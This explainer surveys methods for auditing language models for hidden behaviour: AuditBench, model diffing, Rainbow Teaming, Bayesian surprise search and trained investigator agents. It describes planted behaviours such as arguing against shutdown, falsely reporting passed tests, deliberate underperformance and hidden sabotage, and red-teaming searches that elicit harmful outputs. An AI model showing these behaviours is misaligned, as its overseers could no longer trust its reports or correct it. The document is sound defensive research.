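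The researchers then tried ten ways of eliciting the behaviours without that trigger, such as writing the start of the model's reply or asking it to play another character. None of them distinguished the models with planted behaviours from control models. They failed equally for arguing against shutdown and for leaving work unfinished, as the context explanation predicts. But the prompts were fixed, so the experiment does not show whether an agent free to choose its own subjects would avoid the more serious ones.

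For an agent that relies on conversation, the chance of finding a behaviour is roughly

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{triggered})\times P(\text{recognised}\mid\text{triggered}).$$

The agent succeeded in 17 of 64 runs on Defer-To-Users. It may have made a factual mistake in only those 17 runs and noticed the model's agreement every time, or the model may have agreed with mistakes in all 64 and the agent usually didn't consider this notable. In the first case the agent needs a wider range of scenarios, and in the second it needs to analyse its transcripts better. An operator can tell which by having someone who knows the planted behaviour read the failed runs and count how often it appeared.

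### Detecting a behaviour without its trigger

Kane and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the right context. It tests whether a model learns a behaviour suspiciously easily. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but allows only a small random share of the trainable parameters to change. The result is then compared with training that changes all of them:

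$$R = \frac{e(M_{T,p})}{e(M_{T,1})}.$$

Here $e$ is a judge's score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour after $T$ training steps, and $p$ is the share of parameters allowed to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need little adjustment, so its $R$ should be high even when $p$ is small. The researchers try several values of $p$ because no model can learn the behaviour if $p$ is too small, and every model can if it is too large.

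The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely reports having run code. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, but prompts found in an earlier large-scale search did. With 5% of the parameters free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that were looked for in the earlier search but not found.

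The auditor still has to name the behaviour first, so the method can only test for behaviours the auditor already suspects. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

They also applied it to Qwen3 14B versions of the AuditBench models, and it distinguished all seven they tested from the original model. They had screened 13 and kept only those that clearly showed their planted behaviour. Anyone who uses planted models should do this check first, because it is unfair to mark an agent down for missing a behaviour that the model barely shows. The Llama models in AuditBench's main experiments had all passed a similar check.

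Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to make a model describe its own behaviour. They planted known behaviours in several hundred models and trained a single small add-on that makes each model report what it has learned. The add-on also works on models it was not trained on. With it, AuditBench's standard agent had a detection rate of 59%, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. These figures come from an earlier round of AuditBench results, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

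The add-on was less successful at finding a motive. On a reconstruction of the target from the 2025 game, it got the model to admit to 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. But the model never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model. An audit report listing those 16 correct findings would look impressive but omit the motive, which mattered most.

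The add-on also tends to report behaviours from its training set that the target does not have. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with harmless roles to that set, the rate at which the add-on reported certain misaligned AuditBench behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples biased it against reporting harmful behaviours.

### Would a stronger investigator do better?

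Claude Haiku 4.5 was not the most capable model available even when it was released, and nobody seems to have published AuditBench results with a much stronger investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help with their tools. A stronger model would probably also misread fewer clues, but it is harder to predict whether it would think of more contexts to try.

The closest evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who repeated the 2025 game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original paper. In the earlier games, success had depended on access to the target's training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could sometimes discover the motive without that data, while a sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder helped agents connect an odd habit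 to its cause, but did not increase the number of habits they found. These results cannot be compared with the earlier 13% and 42% because the investigator, its software and the grading had all changed.

The same experiment shows that a strong investigator can look in the wrong place. Agents that could search only the pretraining text won more often than agents that could search all of the target's training data. The pretraining text, the large collection of documents used in the first stage of training, contained the invented Oxford study. Agents with all the data mainly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected misalignment to come from there. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately.

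This is a bias in where the agent looks, and the extra data made it worse. An operator could counter it by assigning a separate agent to each part of the training data instead of letting one agent decide how to divide its time.

### What a planted test cannot measure

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually create them with brief, narrow training, which leaves traces that some tools can detect. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Sheshadri and colleagues also used 12 of their 56 models to develop the tools they later tested, so the results for those models may slightly overstate how well the tools work.

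Some planted behaviours are much harder to find than AuditBench's. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors had to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests, and none of ten detection methods worked reliably. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to two of these models, 33.0% of the responses described something like deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, none of which had that behaviour. The higher rate is a useful warning sign, but it does not show what the models were doing.

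A planted model can also have behaviours that its makers did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their agent's transcripts and found that, in about a fifth of them, some models had continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the KTO training data, which the researchers corrected before retraining the models and repeating the experiments. An agent that had reported this fault would have received no credit, because the score counted only the planted behaviour.

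The list of behaviours is limited to what its designers could imagine. Safety researchers thought of all 14 in AuditBench, and a language model trained on their papers may suggest many of the same ones. Even a detection rate of 100% would not show how well the agent detects behaviours that nobody thought to plant. In AuditBench, the agent is also told that there is something to find, and without that information an agent on an open-ended assignment might never start looking.

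An operator can build a small test that avoids some of these problems. One person plants the behaviours, and another, who doesn't know what they are, writes the agent's instructions. Four models would be enough for a first comparison of severity and context: one that flatters every user, one that flatters only users who mention being doctors, one that encourages emotional dependence in everyone, and one that does so only with doctors. Two more models, trained for the same length of time on ordinary conversations, would show how often the agent raises false alarms. If the agent misses both models that behave differently with doctors, it needs to try more kinds of user. If it misses both models that encourage dependence, it is more likely to have trouble with the subject of emotional dependence itself.

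## Searching for behaviour nobody listed

An operator who cannot name a behaviour in advance can still give an agent a rule for where to look. The agent might look where training changed the model most, in combinations that nobody has tested, or wherever an experimental result differs from its prediction. A fourth approach trains an agent to bring out any behaviour it is given, and requires the operator to describe that behaviour first. The first three need no description, but each requires something else from the operator.

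### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find what changed. If training introduced an unwanted behaviour, the comparison might reveal it even if nobody suspected it. Most studies look at fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the change can be visible even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

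1. Run both versions of the model on 10,000 random web texts and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over the texts.
3. Insert this average difference into a short prompt and see which words the model predicts from it.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, which exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught it.

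In symbols, the average difference at token $j$ over $N$ texts is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right).$$

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats through training on sequences of numbers. The words predicted from its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference added, the model mentioned "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

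The researchers gave results like these to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. The agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models, which had taught them false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a word-guessing game. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the activation differences reached 39%. With the differences and no prompts, the agent reached 82%.

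White-box tools helped the agent in AuditBench much less, but the models here were unusually easy targets. All the texts in a narrow fine-tuning dataset share a subject, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues cancelled this constant signal, all three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

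Mixing one part ordinary web text into ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, which may partly explain the weaker traces. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so the method is least dependable on the training that ordinary models receive.

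Traces of narrow fine-tuning can also hide other changes. The researchers compared some models with versions from before their chat training, so the difference included both chat training and the narrow fine-tuning that followed. The agent still identified the narrow subject about as well as before. If a developer's last training stage used only medical texts, an agent might report a change related to medicine and overlook a subtler change from an earlier stage. Comparing the model before and after each stage would reduce this risk.

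Model diffing has also produced results more directly useful for safety. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, after which it gave misaligned answers to 60–70% of unrelated test prompts. The researchers compared sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that controlled the misalignment, including one for toxic characters. That feature signalled a problem when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, before behavioural tests showed anything wrong. The researchers already knew that such training could cause misalignment, but they did not have to guess which features were responsible.

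#### Comparing only the outputs

Simpler methods can compete with some forms of model diffing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that need only the models' responses. Both started with two models' responses to 1,000 real chatbot prompts.

In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of responses differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and the language model summarises each group as a claim such as "Model A gives more harmful advice". The other method passes the responses through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and finds the features whose frequencies differ most between the two models' responses. Neither method uses the activations of the models being compared, so the study does not show that a language model can replace the method Minder and colleagues used.

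The researchers tested each claim on 500 new pairs of responses. If the claimed difference appears in the right direction in $R$ of $n$ pairs and in the wrong direction in $W$, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{R+W}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{R}{R+W}.$$

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. Both found that a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice promoted harmful actions, but only the simpler method found that its average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Both also found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, which appeared in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%. The simpler method described this as presenting organised information in tables, while the other reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

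An agent that investigated the most frequent differences first would have the wrong priorities here. It would study the claim about tables, which applied to 11.4% of pairs, before the claim about harmful advice, which applied to only 3.4% of pairs in a separate comparison (about 17 out of 500). The claim about harmful advice was right in every pair it applied to.

Both methods missed the assumption in a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. They detected shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive responses, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its responses, and that few of the prompts gave it any reason to, so comparing those responses could not have revealed it. The researchers suggest that access to the model's activations might have helped, but did not test this.

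Newer methods are meant to make small changes easier to see. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains one list of features for both versions of a model and prioritises features that changed. On ten fine-tuned models, it worked better than methods based on sparse autoencoders but only as well as the other methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give every possible next token, and can separate two subjects when fine-tuning covered both. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* exaggerates the difference between such scores, so that rare behaviour acquired in training appears more often.

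### Filling a grid of possibilities

A search that rewards only the most harmful response tends to find one trick that works and repeat it. Quality-diversity search instead looks for many good results that differ from one another. MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm, does this by dividing the possibilities into cells and storing the best result found for each cell in a grid called the archive.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used MAP-Elites for red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model respond harmfully. An operator could use the same procedure to look for other misbehaviour. Each number in the invented archive below is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the best prompt found so far brings out the behaviour.

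| Behaviour | Casual chat | Coding | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hides a mistake | 0.2 | empty | 0.1 |
| Argues against being shut down | 0.3 | 0.1 | empty |

One round of the search might go like this:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random, such as the one for flattery in coding, in which a proud user shows off some faulty code.
2. It picks a different cell to improve, favouring those with weak results. Here it picks the empty cell for hiding a mistake in coding.
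3. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The user now has a meeting in five minutes and wants to hear that the tests passed.
4. The target model responds, and the judge scores the response. If the target reports a failed test as a success and scores 0.5, the new prompt goes into the empty cell. Only a prompt with a higher score can replace it.

The mutator could next apply the idea of a hurried user to medical advice. Reusing stored prompts this way helps, since versions of Rainbow Teaming that ignored them, or changed them only within their own cell, did worse. The real system also compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one, partly because a search can more easily exploit flaws in a numerical score.

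Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid that crossed ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspelling. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts produced unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program chose each cell before the mutator, the model that writes new prompts, wrote anything, partly because the mutator might otherwise miss whole categories. An interpretability agent that tends to choose easy targets would benefit from the same rule.

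#### Who chooses the axes

The search covers only the differences that its axes describe. Suppose the target, like one of the models in AuditBench, praises people more if they work at Anthropic. The invented grid has no axis for who the user is. A prompt that mentions Anthropic might turn up by chance and take the cell for flattery in casual chat, but a slightly more effective prompt about poetry would then replace it. The operator would learn that the model flatters people, but not that it flatters Anthropic employees more.

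Adding an axis for ten kinds of user would fix this but leave fewer attempts per cell. In a 10-by-10 grid, 2,000 rounds allow an average of 20 attempts per cell. The third axis would make 1,000 cells and cut the average to two. The operator also has to think of the right axis, which takes some foresight, though less than naming the exact behaviour. Samvelyan and colleagues expanded their risk categories from an existing list, so their 92% does not cover harms outside those categories.

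*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by how similar their text is instead of using a preset grid. But prompts with very different wording may expose the same fault, and CHIVE's experiments showed that renaming two inputs in a piece of code can be enough to change a model's answer. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a preset grid, accepting a smaller search space so that people can understand its categories.

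*Manifold of Failure* (2026) applied MAP-Elites to language-model failures on a larger scale, with 15,000 rounds for each target model. Outside safety, *DEI* (2026) uses the algorithm to evolve programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer, and *DéjàQ* (2026) uses it to evolve problems for training language models.

Nobody seems to have published a search of this kind over a model's internal components. An interpretability team could try one using a grid of behaviours by layers, recording the strongest evidence so far in each cell. An agent using such a grid would have to look for harmful content in later layers as well as in layer 0, InterpAgent's default.

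### Following surprise

An agent can also predict the result of each experiment and pursue the results that change its beliefs. Bayesian surprise measures that change as the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after it sees the evidence. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explores datasets this way. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, now offers the system to scientists.

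To measure a belief, AutoDiscovery asks a language model $n$ times whether a hypothesis is true. If it answers yes $k$ times, the system represents the belief as a Beta distribution,

$$\text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k).$$

A distribution $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ is a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. Its average is $a/(a+b)$, and it becomes narrower as $a$ and $b$ grow. After the experiment, the system shows the model the results, asks another $n$ times, and adds the new answers to the old ones. The surprise is then

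$$D = \int_0^1 p_{\text{after}}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{before}}(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the probability that the hypothesis is true. If the beliefs do not change, $D$ is 0.

Suppose an agent tests whether a coding model hides failed tests more often when its user is in a hurry. Before the experiment, 3 of 10 answers are yes, which gives $\text{Beta}(4,8)$ and an average belief of 0.33. Afterwards, 9 of 10 are yes, which gives $\text{Beta}(13,9)$ and an average belief of 0.59. The surprise is 1.80. The agent then tests whether the model flatters people who share their poems. The yes answers rise from 9 to 10 out of 10, the average belief rises from 0.83 to 0.91, and the surprise is 0.36.

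AutoDiscovery counts a result as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5, so only the first of the two results counts. Under this rule, an agent gets no credit for confirming a danger it already expected, such as models hiding failed tests from hurried users, however serious the problem.

The system uses the surprising results to decide what to test next. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, with each new one growing out of earlier ones, and chooses the branch with the highest value of

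$$\frac{S}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of surprising results in the branch, $N$ is the number of tests there, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of tests in the larger branch it belongs to, and $C$ sets how much the search favours branches with few tests. With $C=1$ and 100 tests in the larger branch, a branch with 20 surprises in 50 tests scores 0.83. A branch with one surprise in five tests scores 1.56, so the system tries it next.

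#### What AutoDiscovery found

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more results that counted as surprising than other search methods did. Reviewers with graduate training in science or engineering agreed that 67% of its results were surprising. When the researchers guided the search by asking a language model whether each result was surprising, reviewers agreed only 11% of the time. CHIVE's screening relies on direct ratings of this kind.

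More surprising results were not more useful, however. On a scale from 0 to 1, reviewers rated AutoDiscovery's results 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness on average. Searches guided by a language model's opinion of what was surprising, interesting or useful scored almost the same, with 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness.

Ai2 (2026) reports that the system found unexpected immune activity in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had long thought provoked little immune response. Researchers then saw the same pattern in a separate group of patients and found immune cells around tumours in laboratory samples.

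#### Noise and trivia

Those follow-up tests were necessary because a surprise score does not measure the quality of the evidence. In the invented case, the score of 1.80 depends only on how many times the language model answered yes. A lucky result from ten conversations would get the same score as a solid result from ten thousand if the model answered yes equally often for both.

Testing many hypotheses makes this worse because some false ones will pass by chance, as in InterpAgent's search for features. Those the agent had doubted will count as surprising, so the agent will run more of its tests on related ideas. An agent should repeat a surprising experiment on new data before building on the result.

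A real effect can also be surprising but trivial. For example, a model might use fewer commas when the user's name begins with Q, which few people would predict or need to know. Surprise can draw an operator's attention to unfamiliar results, but someone still has to judge how harmful the behaviour could be.

Researchers seem to have tried this method only on other kinds of data, not on the internals of a language model. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), users supply a structured dataset, a description of it and a limit on the number of hypotheses. By late May 2026, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses in fields from oncology to music cognition.

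An interpretability team could give the agent a table with one row per conversation and columns for the topic, the type of user, how active various features were, and whether the model reported its test results truthfully. Without that last column, the agent could not discover that the model hides failures. The choice of columns limits this search much as the choice of axes limits MAP-Elites.

### Training an investigator to bring out a behaviour

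In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigator models to write prompts that make a target model behave in a specified way. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Their method is only partly a search for unlisted behaviour, because the investigator needs either an exact response to bring out or a rubric, a description that a judge can check responses against.

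For an exact response, the training has three stages:

1. Collect the target's responses to many ordinary prompts, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for a desired response, and train it to prefer the ones that make that response more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

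The reward in the third stage is

$$r = \ln p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) - \lambda \ln p_{\text{earlier}}(x\mid y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the desired response and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, some investigators mostly told the target to repeat the desired text. With it, later versions found other methods, such as opening with a heading or summary that the desired text would naturally follow. For a rubric, another model first writes responses that satisfy it, and the investigator then looks for prompts that produce them.

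Given 25 attempts at each rubric, the investigators got Llama 3.1 8B to express 85% of a set of common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. They also elicited 81% of the "aberrant behaviours" that the researchers had extracted from a psychiatric manual. The investigators found ways to trigger these behaviours, but other people had already described them. Still, a manual written for a different purpose can supply thousands of descriptions that a safety team would not have thought of.

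#### Rewarding progress towards rare behaviour

Rare behaviours are difficult to train on because almost every attempt gets no reward. Suppose one prompt produces a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and another once in 1,000. The second is ten times better, but 30 samples from it would contain a harmful response only about 3% of the time.

Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a solution from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI. A separate "proposal" model writes responses that are more likely to show the behaviour. The researchers use these to calculate a minimum for how often the target would show it, which they call the propensity bound. Bounds of this kind usually have the form

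$$\ln P(\text{behaviour}\mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\ln s(y) + \ln p(y\mid x) - \ln q(y)\right],$$

where $q$ is the proposal model, $p$ is the target and $s(y)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the proposal model always writes the same fully harmful response, the right side is simply the logarithm of the target's chance of writing it. The two prompts above would then score −9.2 and −6.9, so the investigator could learn that the second is better before the target had misbehaved even once.

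Transluce's summary of this work, on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, reports that the trained investigators found previously unknown behaviours in several open models, some of which encouraged self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. The investigators had a description of the behaviour and found unexpected situations that caused it. Schwettmann notes that such a search does not show how often those situations arise in real use, which researchers have to estimate separately.

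#### The description can be the weak point

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used related search methods to collect more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models. Some were dangerous and others merely odd, such as answering in Russian when asked about a moral dilemma in English. Some patterns appeared in only 1% of responses, below CHIVE's 30% threshold.

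The project still relied on broad categories of harm and detailed rubrics, and the searches exploited gaps in them. For example, an early rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a case of the behaviour. To close such gaps, people repeatedly read and labelled what the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric until judgments based on it matched their labels. An investigator trained against a loose rubric for deception might produce hundreds of innocent role-plays that the rubric counts as deception.

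Training a specialised investigator may not always be worth the effort. *BLOOM-WILT* brings out described behaviours without fine-tuning an investigator. On a small Qwen model, it raised the average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%.

### What the operator has to supply

| Method | What the operator supplies | What the agent can discover | Common failure | Use on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
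| Model diffing | An earlier version of the model, and suitable prompts if comparing outputs | What training changed | Reports side effects or the subject of the last training stage | Used on activations and outputs, mostly of deliberately fine-tuned models |
| Quality-diversity search | Axes, categories and a judge | Failures in untested combinations | Misses differences that no axis describes | Used on prompts and outputs, apparently not on internal components |
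| Bayesian surprise | A dataset with relevant columns | Results that contradict the agent's expectations | Follows flukes and trivia, and ignores expected dangers | Apparently none; used on scientific datasets |
| Trained investigator | A description of the behaviour | Situations that trigger it | Repeats one trick or exploits the description | Used on prompts and outputs |

Quality-diversity search could find the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman only if one of the search axes related to gender. An agent following surprise would need a column for gender, and a trained investigator would need a description of the assumption. Comparing activations before and after training might reveal the assumption without any such hint, but only if the operator has the earlier version and the training left a clear enough trace.

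The operator can also use one method's findings as input to another. If model diffing reveals that a model's training involved speculative investing, the operator can give a trained investigator a rubric about reckless financial advice, or add financial advice as a column in the grid. The operator then doesn't have to name the behaviour until the first method has found a sign of it.

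## Dividing effort across risks and deciding when to stop

An agent will have more possible targets than time to investigate them, whichever search method the operator uses. The operator has to decide how many runs to give each target and after how many failures to give up on it. To make both decisions, the operator needs a list of risks. An agent shouldn't write that list alone, because it may leave out the same things it would later fail to look for.

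### Building the list

Incident reports describe misbehaviour that people have met in real use, so they give some idea of what is common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites a review of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate accounts of the agent's own work made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes. But people can only report incidents they notice, so a model that hides its mistakes well will rarely appear in these reports.

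AI developers use policies called safety frameworks to set out which dangers they will test for. These mostly cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and tend to leave out everyday harms such as flattery. Their categories are also broad, so an agent cannot investigate "loss of control" until someone defines it as a particular behaviour in a particular situation.

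An agent can run the scenarios in a seed library immediately. Anthropic added 70 scenarios to Petri's library in January 2026. A seed library still covers only what its developers thought of, and in AuditBench, one drew the agent's attention away from some of the planted behaviours.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) can produce many more scenarios, but only for a behaviour that is already on the list. A researcher first describes the behaviour. One model then interprets the description, works out how the behaviour might appear, and invents situations that could bring it out. As in Petri, another model conducts the conversation and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

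Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten behaviours. For each one, they compared a model instructed to show the behaviour with the same model without that instruction. Bloom clearly distinguished the two for nine behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often as the instructed one.

A low rate is harder to interpret because it can depend on which model conducts the conversations. A model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation differed from the ordinary model by about 6 points with most of the models conducting the conversations, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. Bloom also invents tool results and does not reliably check whether code works, so it is better suited to studying flattery than hidden test failures. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure how widespread they are.

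It seems sensible to start the list with the severe dangers named in safety frameworks, add incidents and seeds, and record where each entry came from, so that the operator can see which entries depend on a single source. The operator can then estimate the value of a finding on each target and the probability that one run will produce it.

### An allocation rule

Suppose one run finds a target with probability $q$, and the finding is worth $w$ on whatever scale the operator uses for importance. If the operator plans several runs on that target, run $n+1$ matters only if the first $n$ all fail. The chance of that is $(1-q)^n$, so the extra run adds

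$$w\,q\,(1-q)^n$$

to the expected value of the plan. The best plan gives each run to whichever target has the highest value at that point. If some runs cost more than others, the operator divides the value by the cost first.

In an invented example, flattery is an easy target with $w=1$ and $q=0.9$, and hidden sabotage is a hard one with $w=10$ and $q=0.01$.

| Runs already planned on the target | Value of one more run on flattery | Value of one more run on sabotage |
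|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.098 |

The first run goes to flattery, the easy target. A second run on flattery would add only 0.09, while a first run on sabotage would add 0.10, so the next run goes to sabotage. With 100 runs in total, the rule gives 2 to flattery and 98 to sabotage. That plan is worth about 7.3, compared with 5.0 for an even split, and has a 63% chance of finding the sabotage.

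An agent that earns the same reward for every finding ignores $w$. Suppose there are fifty easy targets like flattery and one like sabotage. Even a second run on an easy target has a 9% chance of producing a new finding, compared with 1% for a run on sabotage, so the agent would spend all 100 runs on the easy targets. If its reward also counted near-duplicates, such as ten features for Spanish verbs, as new findings, it might never reach sabotage, even with more runs.

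Even with $w$ included, the rule would give sabotage only 11 of the 100 runs, because so many easy targets are still worth a second look. An operator who finds this too few either thinks sabotage matters more than ten times as much as flattery, and should raise $w$, or wants to reserve some runs for severe risks regardless of the formula.

Both $q$ and $w$ are guesses. If the true $q$ for sabotage is 0.001, its first run is worth only 0.01, and a second run on flattery is the better choice. The operator can recalculate the plan with each $q$ ten times higher and ten times lower to see which decisions change. Tests on planted behaviours give a starting value for $q$, but $w$ is a judgement about harm that no test can supply. Several people should set $w$ independently before the agent reports anything, so that an exciting result does not lead them to overrate its topic.

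The formula also treats runs as independent. An agent that starts every run with the same idea will keep failing for the same reason, so its tenth run will be worth less than the formula implies. Changing the instructions or tools between runs makes the assumption more realistic.

A small pilot can improve the guesses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a similar choice between writing many prompts with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one, to find the single prompt most likely to make a target model give harmful instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 pilot prompts per model to forecast which model would produce the more effective prompt for the same budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% where the two results differed more than a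 hundredfold, so pilots seem to help most when the choice makes a large difference.

### When a search finds nothing

The value of a planned run falls with $n$ because an earlier run may already have succeeded. Once $n$ runs have failed, further runs are less worthwhile for a different reason: the behaviour may be absent. How strongly a failure suggests this depends on $q$. An operator who starts out 50% sure that a model flatters its users should be only 9% sure after one failed run, while an operator who starts out 50% sure of hidden sabotage should still be 27% sure after 100.

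The operator can use the same reasoning to decide in advance how many failed runs to allow before stopping. AuditBench's agent found the Defer-To-Users behaviour in about 27% of its runs, so it would miss that behaviour ten times in a row only about 5% of the time. For the hard target in the example, the operator would need about 300 failed runs in a row to reach the same confidence.

If the operator instead wants to know how common a behaviour could be in ordinary use, the agent can read a random sample of conversations. Suppose the behaviour appears in a share $p$ of conversations, and $n$ of them contain no case. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

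$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appears in 300 test conversations could still occur in up to 1% of all conversations, or 10,000 a day for a model with a million conversations a day. If the judge recognises only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 2%.

The rule of three treats every conversation without a case alike, although some may have come much closer to producing one. Jones and colleagues make use of that difference. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. The risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. They find that if $Q(n)$ is the highest probability to expect among $n$ prompts, then roughly

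$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in a test.

Suppose, to simplify, that the worst of 100 prompts has a probability $Q$ of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.001. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about 2%. A tester who sampled each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

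Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

The method requires a named behaviour and assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. It also requires many samples per prompt, unless researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly, as Jones and colleagues did in most of their tests. An operator who can accept these conditions should prefer a forecast to a count of zero when deciding whether to stop.

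### Estimating how much is still unseen

The methods above concern a target on the list. To estimate how much lies outside it, statisticians look at what the search has found only once. If an agent reads 200 random conversations and six behaviours each appear in exactly one of them, it is probably still meeting new behaviours at a noticeable rate. If every behaviour has appeared many times, new ones are probably rare. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is new is

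$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of behaviours seen once and $n$ is the number of observations, counting one behaviour per conversation. Here it is 6 in 200, or 3%.

Chao's estimator uses the number seen twice, $f_2$, to estimate a minimum for the total:

$$\hat S = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

If the agent has seen 31 behaviours, six of them once and four twice, there are probably at least 35 or 36 in total.

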